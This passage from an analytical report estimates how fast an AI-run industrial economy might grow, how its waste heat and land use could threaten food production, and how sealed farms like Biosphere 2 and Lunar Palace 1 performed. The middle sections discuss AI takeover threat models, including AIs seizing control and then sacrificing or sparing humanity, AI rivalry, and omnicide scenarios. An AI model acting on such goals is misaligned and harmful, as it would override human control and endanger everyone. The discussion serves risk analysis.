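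Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper. Across the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern, after every three doublings the same effort would build twice as many robots, and the doubling time would halve. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each, so that twelve doublings would take less than six years.

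Davidson and Hadshar use living things to gauge how fast robot doublings might eventually become. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so the researchers treat days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but unlike robot production, their reproduction doesn't require making steel.

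### A growth rate from trade between industries

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. Binder uses input-output tables, the government statistics that record how much each industry buys from every other, and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

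The method is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with one industry, which makes machines. Let x be its yearly output. It uses up a share m of that output as materials. It needs machines worth c times its yearly output, and a share w of them wears out each year. If it invests everything else in new machines, it grows at a rate g, and

x = m·x + w·c·x + g·c·x,

which gives

g = (1 − m)/c − w.

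If m is 0.5, c is 0.75 and w is 0.1, then g is about 0.57 a year. The doubling time is 0.69/g, or 1.2 years.

Binder's version covers 398 American industries. The output x becomes a list with one entry per industry, and m, c and w become tables. A shortage in one industry holds back others. Machine builders, for example, can't work without steel. He therefore looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. That mix contains far more metal, machinery and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

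He then adds the cost of replacing people. He assumes $30,000 for a robot's body and $425,000 for a computer server, including its share of the data centre. One server could do the mental work of more than a hundred workers. These prices matter little. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at today's factory hours.

Other adjustments slow growth somewhat. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, new energy sources would have to replace fossil fuels, and a half-finished factory produces nothing. Binder assumes that mining needs twice as much equipment, and that delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The resulting doubling times are below. The "emergency" column assumes the output that factories could sustain in a national emergency.

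| Use of output | Factories at emergency pace | Factories running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvest everything | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Consume part of it | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These figures assume that AI and robots can already do every job, and that technology improves no further. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder considers how existing technology might allow faster growth, for example if firms built cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and stopped providing for human staff.

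An AI economy also could not start at its fastest growth rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder explains that the United States makes too little machinery and raw metal for such growth, and he estimates that the transition would take several years. Fuel would become a problem early on, since by his estimate the remaining oil could support only about twice today's stock of buildings and machines. Further growth would need another energy source, and that choice would affect both how much the planet warms and how much land remains for farming.

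### What a possible speed leaves open

Most economists do not expect such rapid growth. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 work for the common view that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth, about as much as earlier widely used technologies did. Binder thinks this amounts to predicting that machines will not take over all human work, and he accepts that the prediction may be right.

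Automating all work would have a much larger effect on growth than automating nearly all of it. Suppose a product requires ten tasks of equal length and machines learn to do nine of them instantly. The remaining task still takes a person as long as before, so output per worker rises tenfold and then stops growing. In some economic models, growth stays modest even when automation is almost complete, because the jobs that still need people limit the rest of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage has a similar limit, so the doublings can continue only if machines take over the remaining human tasks too.

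Chip production might be another obstacle. The most advanced chips come from a few very complex factories that depend on specialised machines, and some of Binder's readers doubt that this industry could double every year. He replies that chips would be a small share of the equipment required, so the economy could afford to spend much more on making them. His reply deals with the cost, but it is less clear that money could shorten the waiting times.

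In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about the calculations. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems fair, because input-output tables can show how fast factories could multiply if robots ran them, but not whether anyone will build such robots or whether governments would let them spread. Growth has been much slower so far. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Annual doubling is therefore best treated as a scenario whose consequences are worth working out.

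### How machines warm a planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use, from drills to computers, ends up as heat. A more efficient machine does more work with the same energy, but it still turns nearly all of it into heat. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, within two hundred years people would release about as much heat as the Earth gets from the sun.

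Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming with an energy balance, in which the heat that reaches the ground equals the heat that leaves it. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam study which planets could support life, and they wanted to know how long a civilisation could keep growing before it spoiled its own planet. Their balance is

(S/4)·(1 − A) + Q = τ·σ·T⁴.

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). Dividing S by four averages the light that falls on the Earth's disc over the whole globe, including the night side. A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, so the planet absorbs an average of 238 W/m². Q is the waste heat from human energy use. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero, and σ is a physical constant. τ accounts for the heat that the atmosphere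 sends back down.

Without waste heat, the surface would be at its present average of about 288 K, or 15°C, so 238 = τ·σ·288⁴. Dividing the full balance by this one removes τ and σ:

(T/288)⁴ = 1 + Q/238.

The warming is therefore

ΔT = 288 · [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1].

Present energy use averages about 0.04 W/m² over the whole Earth. Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 W/m², almost seventy times as much, so waste heat hardly matters for the world's climate today. But after n doublings, Q is 0.04 · 2ⁿ, and the formula then gives the following results.

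| Doublings | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.1°C |
| 5 | 32 | 1.3 | 0.4°C |
| 6 | 64 | 2.6 | 0.8°C |
| 7 | 128 | 5 | 1.5°C |
| 8 | 256 | 10 | 3°C |
| 9 | 512 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 41 | 12°C |
| 11 | 2,048 | 82 | 22°C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 164 | 40°C |

If energy use doubled every year, the first column would also give the number of years.

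The first five doublings together warm the planet by 0.4°C, and the next five by more than 11°C. If people waited for 1.5°C of warming before they reacted, the waste heat would be enough for 6°C two years later and 12°C three years later. If growth sped up as robots became cheaper, on the schedule described earlier, the three doublings from 1.5°C to 12°C would take about seven and a half months.

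Energy use would therefore give much clearer warning than temperature. By the time waste heat had warmed the world by 1.5°C, industry would be using 128 times as much energy as the world does now, an increase that would be hard to miss. Noticing it would not guarantee that anyone could still do something about it.

Hultgren and colleagues estimate that farming would suffer but continue at 3°C of warming, although they assume that farmers have decades to adjust. For higher temperatures, Balbi and Lingam rely on other research. One set of simulations suggests that a rapid rise of about 6°C could make ecosystems collapse around the world. At about 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At roughly 42°C, the planet could begin to lose its oceans, because so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and escape into space.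 In the table, warming rises from the first of these levels almost to the last in three doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar also consider how many robots the Earth could support. They imagine a hundred trillion, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body, and together running on 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Their total power use would average about 20 W/m² over the globe. If the power came from reactors, the waste heat would warm the world by 6°C. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that heat sets a limit, but they put it at the point where the Earth produces significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, waste heat equal to less than a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would be enough to cause serious harm.

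### What the simple balance leaves out

The table starts from the energy use of the whole world. Robot factories that started with 1 per cent of it would need between six and seven doublings to reach the table's starting point. The table also assumes that energy use grows as fast as production. If engineers cut the energy needed for each product to a tenth, production could double another 3.3 times for the same energy use.

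The formula gives an average for the whole planet, but machines would release their heat in particular places. Large cities are already measurably warmer because of the energy people use in them. If all the waste heat came from land, which covers 29 per cent of the globe, land would receive on average more than three times the global figure per square metre before winds carried some of the heat away. Farms near the factories would suffer earlier than the table indicates, and remote islands would suffer later.

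The real planet would probably also warm more than the formula predicts, because the formula leaves out effects such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps heat. Balbi and Lingam tested it on a projection for the United States and western Europe, where waste heat might reach 1.2 W/m² by 2100. Their formula gives 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. They therefore treat their results as underestimates.

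The oceans work in the other direction, at least for a while. The table shows the temperature the planet would reach if the heat stayed constant long enough for the water to catch up, but under annual doubling the water never would. When heat grows at rate g, the share of the eventual warming that has already arrived is roughly

1/(1 + g·R),

where R is the time in which the upper ocean responds. This is the same arithmetic as in the gap equation for human adaptation. For annual doubling, g is 0.69. If only the top 50 metres of the sea have to warm, R is about 1.4 years and half of the warming has arrived. If the top 150 metres have to warm, R is about 4.3 years and a quarter has arrived. The oceans would therefore delay each row of the table by one to two doublings, or one to two years. If industry doubled every three months, the delay would be only seven to eleven months. Land heats up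 faster than water, so fields would get less of this protection.

The source of the energy makes a difference too. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Solar panels use light that was already on its way to Earth, and they warm the planet only because they are darker than whatever they cover and reflect less of that light back into space. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

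Qₛ = P · (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ),

where P is the power the panels supply and Aₛ is the share of light they reflect. With A at 0.3 and Aₛ at 0.1, the extra heat is 22 per cent of the power, which would delay the warming by about two doublings.

But this assumes perfect panels. If they turned only a fifth of the light they absorbed into electricity, they would have to cover five times the area, and the extra heat would be about 1.1 times the electricity. That is still much less than the heat from a nuclear power station, which typically releases about three units per unit of electricity.

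A solar economy would face a different problem, because panels need land. Sunlight above the atmosphere averages 340 W/m² over the globe. If half of it reached the ground and panels converted a fifth of what arrived, covering all the world's land would supply about 10 W/m² averaged over the whole planet. Energy use would reach that level after eight doublings from today, when an economy running on reactors would have warmed the world by 3°C. After five doublings, panels would need about an eighth of the land, roughly as much as all the world's crops occupy now. The panels could go in deserts or at sea first, so they would not have to displace farms immediately.

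### Sixty-seven years to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply similar physics to the growth of AI as it is today. Robert Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, using the formula

t = k/r,

where t is the time in years, r is the yearly growth rate of energy use, and k measures how far energy use has to grow, on a logarithmic scale. For a boiling surface they find that k is about 10. At 1 per cent growth a year, the Earth would boil after a thousand years. At 15 per cent, which they give as the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it would boil after 67.

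Their value of k matches a starting temperature of 255 K (−18°C), which is how warm the Earth appears from space. The surface is 33 degrees warmer, at 288 K. Starting from that temperature gives a k of 9.3 and a boiling surface after 62 years. The correction is small because the number of years depends on a logarithm. For the same reason, the estimate doesn't require an exact figure for today's energy use.

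According to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, 67 years is an upper bound, because the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before it boiled. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would double every 4.6 years, and by Balbi and Lingam's balance the waste heat would be enough for 12°C of warming after about 46 years.

The physics is sound, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of a small sector to all the energy the world uses. The sector used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a sixth of the world's energy use, so the sector's share of the total is roughly one part in four hundred. Growing at 15 per cent a year, it would take about forty years to reach today's world energy use, and the surface would boil after about a century. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves project that AI will not use as much electricity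 as the rest of the world combined until about 2050.

Even 15 per cent may not be a lasting trend. The figures appear to cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. *Compute at Scale* (2023) reports that data centres' energy use had stayed roughly constant over the previous five years because efficiency kept improving. That is hard to reconcile with Nachtrieb and Smith's claim that AI's power demand has grown by about 13 per cent a year since 2015. The difference may arise partly because they plot data centres' capacity, which can grow faster than electricity use. More recent growth does look fast. An opinion article in Scientific American puts the increase in American data centres' electricity demand at 16 per cent in 2025. But builders in Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia had already paused projects by 2023 because the local grids had no spare power.

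Nachtrieb and Smith say the growth might slow if electricity becomes too expensive, chips become more efficient, or developers run out of human writing to train their models on. It might also slow because companies are moving from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task.

Data centres are also growing today for a different reason than in Binder's calculation. People pay for the chips, and human workers build the power stations. An industrial explosion would be fast because robots would build power stations without human workers. Extending today's trend therefore can't show that such growth is coming, and a slowdown in data-centre construction wouldn't rule it out.

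### Competition for what food production needs

A growing AI economy could reduce the food supply well before its heat did, by using the same land, water, fuel and raw materials. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025), a review of the consequences of AI's expansion, describes how even today's AI needs more and more natural resources. Data centres use water for cooling that farmers may need for irrigation. New mines and solar farms could take over fields, and factories could outbid farmers for diesel. Natural gas is both a fuel and a raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. Resilient foods made from gas and wood would be affected too. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that feeding everyone on microbial protein would take a little over a third of the world's gas. Suppose an AI economy started by using 1 per cent of a fixed gas supply and doubled its use every year. After six years it would use 64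 per cent, leaving just about enough to feed everyone on microbial protein. Before the end of the seventh year it would use all the gas.

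## Whether the disruption would stop while people could still eat

An AI economy that had burned all the natural gas would have to find another source of energy or stop growing. No quantity can keep doubling forever, and Nachtrieb and Smith point out that even sunlight is finite, as is the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors.

When growth stops, an escalating disruption becomes a lasting shift, and people can catch up with the new conditions if some way of producing food still works. Growth would have to stop early for that to happen. Roughly estimated, using reactors to supply about 250 times today's energy use would already cause 3°C of warming, and supplying about 30 times today's use with ordinary solar panels would take up as much land as all the world's crops.

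### How high the physical ceiling is

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a shortage of raw materials would stop an industrial explosion. The human body can do physical work and is made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so they expect energy to be the limit. Binder agrees that a shortage of minerals would not stop it, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output and even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

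Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. They cite Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough research note, which estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now.

The table uses Balbi and Lingam's energy balance to convert these factors into warming. The "ideal panels" reflect a tenth of the light and turn the rest into electricity, which no real panel does.

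| Energy use compared with today | Average over the Earth (W/m²) | Warming with reactors | Warming with ideal panels | Share of the Earth's surface under ideal panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11°C | 3°C | 26% |
| 3,000 times | 120 | 31°C | 8°C | 78% |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80°C | — | More than 100% |

Even at the bottom of this range, reactors would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to about 26°C. Ideal panels would warm the planet much less, but they would cover an area equal to 90% of Earth's land. Farms would have room only if most of the panels floated at sea. Panels with today's efficiency could not supply 1,000 times today's energy use even if they covered the whole planet.

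Solar power limits how hot the planet can get. The Earth now absorbs 238 of the 340 W/m² of sunlight that reach it. If perfectly black panels covered the whole surface and the planet reflected nothing, it would absorb all 340 and warm by about 27°C, which is far too much for ordinary farming. It could get hotter only if mirrors or panels in space sent it more energy.

Growth might slow gradually as it approached a ceiling. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve,

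D = K/(1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t/T)),

where D is energy use as a multiple of today's, K is the ceiling, t is the time in years and T is the doubling time at the start. If K is 1,000 and T is one year, energy use reaches 250 times today's level after 8.4 years. Without any ceiling it would take 8.0 years. A ceiling that far above the dangerous level would buy people only about five months. If K were 200, by contrast, even reactors would never warm the world by more than about 2.4°C.

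Growth could also stop well before it reached any physical limit. Forethought leaves out human decisions and warns that regulation or diminishing returns might slow progress much earlier. Computing could grow without using more energy. Forethought estimates that chips could do about 200 times as much work per unit of energy with present kinds of technology, and about a million times as much near the physical limit. But an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would have reason to use more energy as well as better chips.

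### Whether machines would keep the planet cool for themselves

Machines also have to shed heat. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the heat computers produce is strictly proportional to the scale and speed of their computation. An AI might therefore limit warming to protect its own equipment.

It would have little reason to stop at a temperature that suits crops, because a hotter planet costs machines very little. The largest share of its heat that a power station can turn into work is

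1 − T_C/T_H,

where T_C is the temperature of the cooling water and T_H that of the steam, both in kelvin. With steam at 550°C, this share is 65.0 per cent if the water is at 15°C and 63.5 per cent if it is at 27°C. For computers, the smallest amount of energy that can erase one bit of information rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so 12°C of warming would add about 4 per cent. Many chips run at 60°C or more, which means they can still lose heat to air at 45°C, although they need more cooling equipment. Rice pollen can become sterile above 38°C.

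Machines would gain little from a colder planet either. Even cooling as severe as in the nuclear winter simulation would reduce the minimum energy for erasing a bit by only about 3 per cent. Machines can work over a much wider range of temperatures than crops, so machines' needs are a poor guide to where an AI would stop.

An AI could also keep the temperature steady while its industry grew by blocking some of the sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and shades in space. A shade would have to remove about 17 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs to cancel the heat from reactors at 1,000 times today's energy use, and half of it at 3,000 times. Crops would then grow in weak light at normal temperatures, which is easier than growing them in a nuclear winter, when the ground is freezing as well as dark. If farmers could manage with half the light, the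 shade would allow three to four more doublings.

But the shade would have to grow with industry, and people would depend on the AI to maintain it. If the shade failed, the full warming would follow within years. It would also suit only an economy that ran on reactors, because a shade reduces the light that reaches solar panels.

Overheating might instead damage the machines enough to make industry collapse. Waste heat would then stop, and the upper ocean would lose most of its extra warmth within several years, so the disruption would fade like a one-off shock. Stored food would again be useful to anyone who had survived the peak, but the collapse would not restore fields under factories or mines.

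### Moving industry into space

Most of the room for growth is beyond the Earth. Forethought estimates that solar collectors in space could capture about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation could avoid overheating its planet by moving industry into space or onto lifeless worlds.

The timing matters because an AI would have to build its first rockets and space factories on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth would eventually have to slow until industry could expand beyond the planet, which implies that industry might come close to the Earth's limits first. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation would get into space before it made its home planet uninhabitable.

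Suppose energy use doubled every year and all further growth moved into space after six doublings. If reactors supplied the energy, the planet would eventually warm by 0.8°C, or by 6°C if the move came three years later. Moving only part of the new industry would help much less. If half of each year's new factories stayed on Earth, industry there would grow almost as before, about one doubling behind the total.

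Industry in space could also block the Earth's sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI might surround the sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would lose only about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy. Yudkowsky argues that such a small loss doesn't mean the AI would leave the gap. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.

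The comparison is a reply to people who think an AI would spare the Earth simply because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky accepts that it leaves open whether the AI would have some other reason to spare it. If the AI had none, the kind of darkness considered in the food models would be permanent, and the cold would become far worse than in a nuclear winter.

### What restraint would cost an AI

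Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research, thinks an AI probably would have a reason to keep people alive. He estimates that doing so would delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. If industry doubled every year, a month's delay would leave the AI with about 6 per cent less industry on any given date. But the loss would be tiny in the long run, so he thinks slight concern for people could be reason enough.

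Greenblatt's rough estimates all assume that AIs have already taken over. He puts the chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, at about 25 per cent. He expects about half of the people alive at the takeover to die. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, and the rest comes from AIs that want to kill people and from the struggle for power itself.

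He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a slight motive would fail to save them. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough to save people. After allowing for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

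These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort". The result depends heavily on the first number, the 85 per cent chance of at least a little concern. One reader replied that he could not put this chance above 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to about 10.

Other critics doubt that slight concern would lead to restraint. A homeowner may like having hedgehogs in the garden and still pave it over to make a parking space. An AI could likewise prefer a world with people to the same world without them, yet sacrifice them for a larger data centre. Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI being willing to give up something for people, which is more than a mild preference.

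The AI might also care about something slightly different from people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. In the discussion below the essay, he says an AI may well care a little about something like humans, but might replace them with an altered version it liked better. People who protect nature might similarly change wild animals so that they no longer suffered.

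An AI that did want to keep people alive might choose a way that took few resources. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans while keeping some people in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. We therefore couldn't infer from human survival that farms outside could still grow food.

Survival that depends on someone else's restraint is not evidence that adaptation works. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining ones are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Those horses did not survive by adapting to the car. Similarly, if an AI stopped its industry at 2°C of warming because it cared about people, their survival would not show that better seed and seaweed farms could have kept up if the AI had continued.

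Adaptation could still reduce how much an AI would lose by holding back. If people could feed themselves at 3°C of warming instead of 1.5°C, an AI that wanted to spare them could let industry on Earth double once more. But if sparing them would delay the AI by only about a month in total, as Greenblatt thinks, this difference would rarely change its decision.

### Why rivals might not stop

An economy that served people might stop growing because they had enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, its waste heat would warm the world by only about 0.1°C.

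Binder does not expect countries to stop the disruption while people can still eat. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could keep the technology out of every other country, and the temptation to use it would never go away. "Someone would say yes," he writes. His interview with Moorhouse also covers why competition makes restraint unstable.

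The pressure to reinvest rather than consume could be strong. Binder estimates that an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, and about every year if it reinvested nearly everything. After ten years, the first economy would be 64 times its original size and the second about 1,000 times. A country that consumed half its output would then have about one-sixteenth the industry of a rival that started at the same size and consumed almost nothing, and perhaps a correspondingly weaker army.

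Restraint by one country would also do little for the climate. Suppose ten equal rivals doubled their energy use every year, and one of them stopped. That would delay any given level of warming by less than two months. The country that stopped would bear the whole burden but share the small benefit with the other nine.

Binder's argument concerns governments deciding whether to allow robots at all. A limit on total energy use would restrict them less, because they could keep growing for several years before reaching it. It would also be easier to check, since power stations producing a hundred times today's energy would be hard to hide. But the rivals would have to agree on the limit while each still hoped to win.

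The same problem could arise between AIs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's essay that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He agrees with Greenblatt that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month. That delay would hardly matter to a single AI with no rivals, but in a war even a few days' lead could decide which AI got most of the resources. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so any such conflict would be short. Competition would then not force the winner to destroy the climate, and people's survival would depend on the winner's goals.

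*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how competition could lead to mass starvation without anyone intending to kill. This is one of the paper's scenarios for "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. In it, useful robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and become the main buyers of goods. In more and more regions, landowners earn more by covering their fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines than by growing food.

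Normally a food shortage raises prices, which gives farmers a reason to plant more. In this story a shortage doesn't lead to more planting, because most people have no income and cannot outbid the machines. They also have too few votes to protect farmland. When some of them turn to violence, the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

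Critch and Tsimerman offer this as an example of how such an event could happen and give no probability for it. The story depends on people losing both their income and their political power. Binder suggests people could lose both together, because a government that got its revenue and soldiers from machines would no longer need its citizens, much as rulers who live on oil money can already ignore theirs. He adds that this is not inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

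Solar panels could compete for farmland several doublings before waste heat became dangerous, so farming could disappear long before the planet overheated. Heat-tolerant seed would not help farmers who had lost their fields to panels. Panels might be built on farmland even if desert were available, because flat farmland near roads and power lines could be cheaper to build on.

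## Sealed food production and refuges

Farmers who lost their fields to heat or solar panels could still try to grow food indoors. People can choose the temperature, light and air in a sealed building, so breeders don't have to keep adapting crops to the conditions outside. Wheat that grows well at 22°C can keep growing at 22°C whether the world outside warms by 2°C or 12°C.

Sealed farms answer the objection from continuing growth better than remote islands do, because they can be isolated from the outside air. Engineers have tested such farms, mostly for bases on the Moon or Mars. Other researchers have studied refuges, places where a small group could outlast a catastrophe.

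### What still crosses the wall

A sealed farm can keep its air, water and soil inside, but it needs energy from outside, and nearly all of that energy turns into heat that has to be removed. *The calorically restricted low-fat nutrient-dense diet in Biosphere 2* (Walford, Harris and Gunion, 1992) describes Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona, as closed to materials but open to sunlight, electric power and heat. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, its generators supplied 700 kilowatts on average and 1,500 at peak, for eight people. That average is about 88 kilowatts each, some 35 times the world's present energy use per person. But the building also contained a rainforest and a small ocean, which a plain farm would not need.

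Getting rid of heat is easy while the surroundings are cooler than the crops, because heat flows out by itself and fans or circulating water can speed it up. When it is hotter outside than inside, people need a heat pump, the kind of machine that cools a refrigerator. The least work W that removes an amount of heat Q is

W = Q · (T_out − T_in)/T_in,

where T_in and T_out are the temperatures inside and outside, in kelvin. The table applies this to a farm at 24°C. The last column is a rough estimate for a real machine. It assumes coils 10 degrees colder than the room and 10 degrees hotter than the outside air, and two and a half times the minimum work between them.

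| Temperature outside | Minimum electricity per 100 units of heat removed | Rough figure for a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 0 | 17 |
| 34°C | 3 | 26 |
| 44°C | 7 | 35 |
| 64°C | 13 | 52 |

Outside air 40 degrees hotter roughly triples the electricity needed for cooling. This is expensive, but a farm with plenty of power could stay cool on a planet too hot for ordinary crops. The pace of change might cause more trouble than the temperature, because with annual doubling the farm would soon need much larger cooling equipment than it was built with.

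The choice of site also affects cooling. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) examine how refuges could keep a small population alive, ideally without any contact with the Earth's surface. An underground refuge would overheat unless its heat could escape, so they suggest networks of pipes and sites near running groundwater or in ice. Ice would be a poor choice in a world that kept warming. Digging deeper doesn't help, because rock gets about 25°C hotter with every kilometre of depth.

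Sealed systems also lose materials, because gases leak through seals or react with the walls and some nutrients end up in waste that nobody can turn back into fertiliser. Pumps and lamps wear out. An LED lamp rated for 50,000 hours reaches that age in less than six years if it runs day and night. People could store spare parts, but these would run out, as stored grain does. Production would then depend on working factories, as it does for other industrial foods.

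### Eight people in Biosphere 2

Eight people entered Biosphere 2 in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Silverstone and Nelson (1996), in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*, report that 2,000 square metres of crops supplied about 80 per cent of the crew's nutritional needs. The rest came from seed stock and from crops grown and stored in the building before the doors closed, according to the Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014). The foundation also says the farm became better able to feed all eight people as it matured.

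Food was short at first. The crew's diet averaged 1,780 kcal a day in the early period that Walford and colleagues studied, and 2,200 over the whole two years. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* attributes the small harvests to glass that let in too little light and to unusually cloudy skies caused by an El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that changes the weather elsewhere. Everyone lost weight for the first eight months but stayed healthy.

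A sealed greenhouse can still depend on the weather. The glass kept out outside air, but the crops still needed sunlight, which the clouds reduced. In a nuclear winter, or if an AI had placed a shade in front of the sun, a farm like this would need lamps and power to run them.

In Biosphere 2, the air was a bigger problem than the food. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*, a report on a much shorter experiment with one person and some plants, recounts that oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9 to 14.2 per cent in 16 months, and the operators had to add more from outside. Organic matter in the soil had used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned this carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed it, forming calcium carbonate.

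Sealing protected the crew from changes in the outside air, but the oxygen inside fell steadily, by about 0.4 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have dropped below 10 per cent in less than another year. A decline a tenth as fast might have seemed harmless, at only 0.7 percentage points in 16 months, but it would have brought oxygen down to 14.2 per cent in about 13 years.

Nelson and Dempster (1996) nevertheless describe the crew as thinner but in good overall health when they left the building, and the life support system as viable. Both were assessing a project they had worked on: Mark Nelson was one of the eight crew members, and William Dempster directed systems engineering. The system kept the crew alive for two years, but only with extra oxygen.

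### Lunar Palace 1

Lunar Palace 1 is a much smaller facility in Beijing, with a floor area of 160 square metres and a volume of 500 cubic metres. *Microbiomes of air dust*, a study of the air inside, reports that its longest trial ran from May 2017 to May 2018. Eight volunteers took turns in two crews of four. The first crew stayed for 60 days, the second for 200, and the first then returned for 110. The facility therefore supported people for 370 days, but nobody stayed more than 200 days at a time.

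The crew grew 35 kinds of plants under lamps, on 120 square metres of growing space stacked in three layers. They fed inedible plant parts to mealworms, which they ate for protein, and let microbes break down most of the other waste. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system recycled or regenerated 98.2 per cent of the materials the crew needed to survive, including all the oxygen and water, but recovered only 67 per cent of the solid waste.

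Water probably accounts for most of the 98.2 per cent. Four people used about 74 kilograms of water a day, compared with perhaps 2 kilograms of food by dry weight. The facility produced all the plant-based food the crew needed, but only 73 per cent of their whole diet by dry weight, and the rest came from outside. At that rate, four people would need six to seven tonnes of outside food over thirty years. This is far less than if they grew nothing, and they could store that much if it kept.

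A few hours without photosynthesis make no difference to the atmosphere outdoors, but carbon dioxide builds up quickly in a sealed room because it holds so little air. When the operators cut the power for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by roughly 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, then returned to normal within a day. At that rate, it would have risen from 600 parts per million to 5,000, above which plants grow less well, in about 15 hours.

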